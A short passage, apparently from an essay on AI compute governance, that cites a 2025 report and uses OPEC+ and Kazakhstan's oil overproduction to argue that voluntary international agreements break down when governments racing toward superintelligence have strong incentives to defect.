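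*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts voluntary measures as an early step, but argues that they will not be enough when the incentives to break them are strong. OPEC+'s experience supports this. Kazakhstan repeatedly signed compensation schedules but kept overproducing because it wanted to use one expanded oil field. A government that believed it was close to controlling a superintelligence would have a much stronger motive to break its promise.
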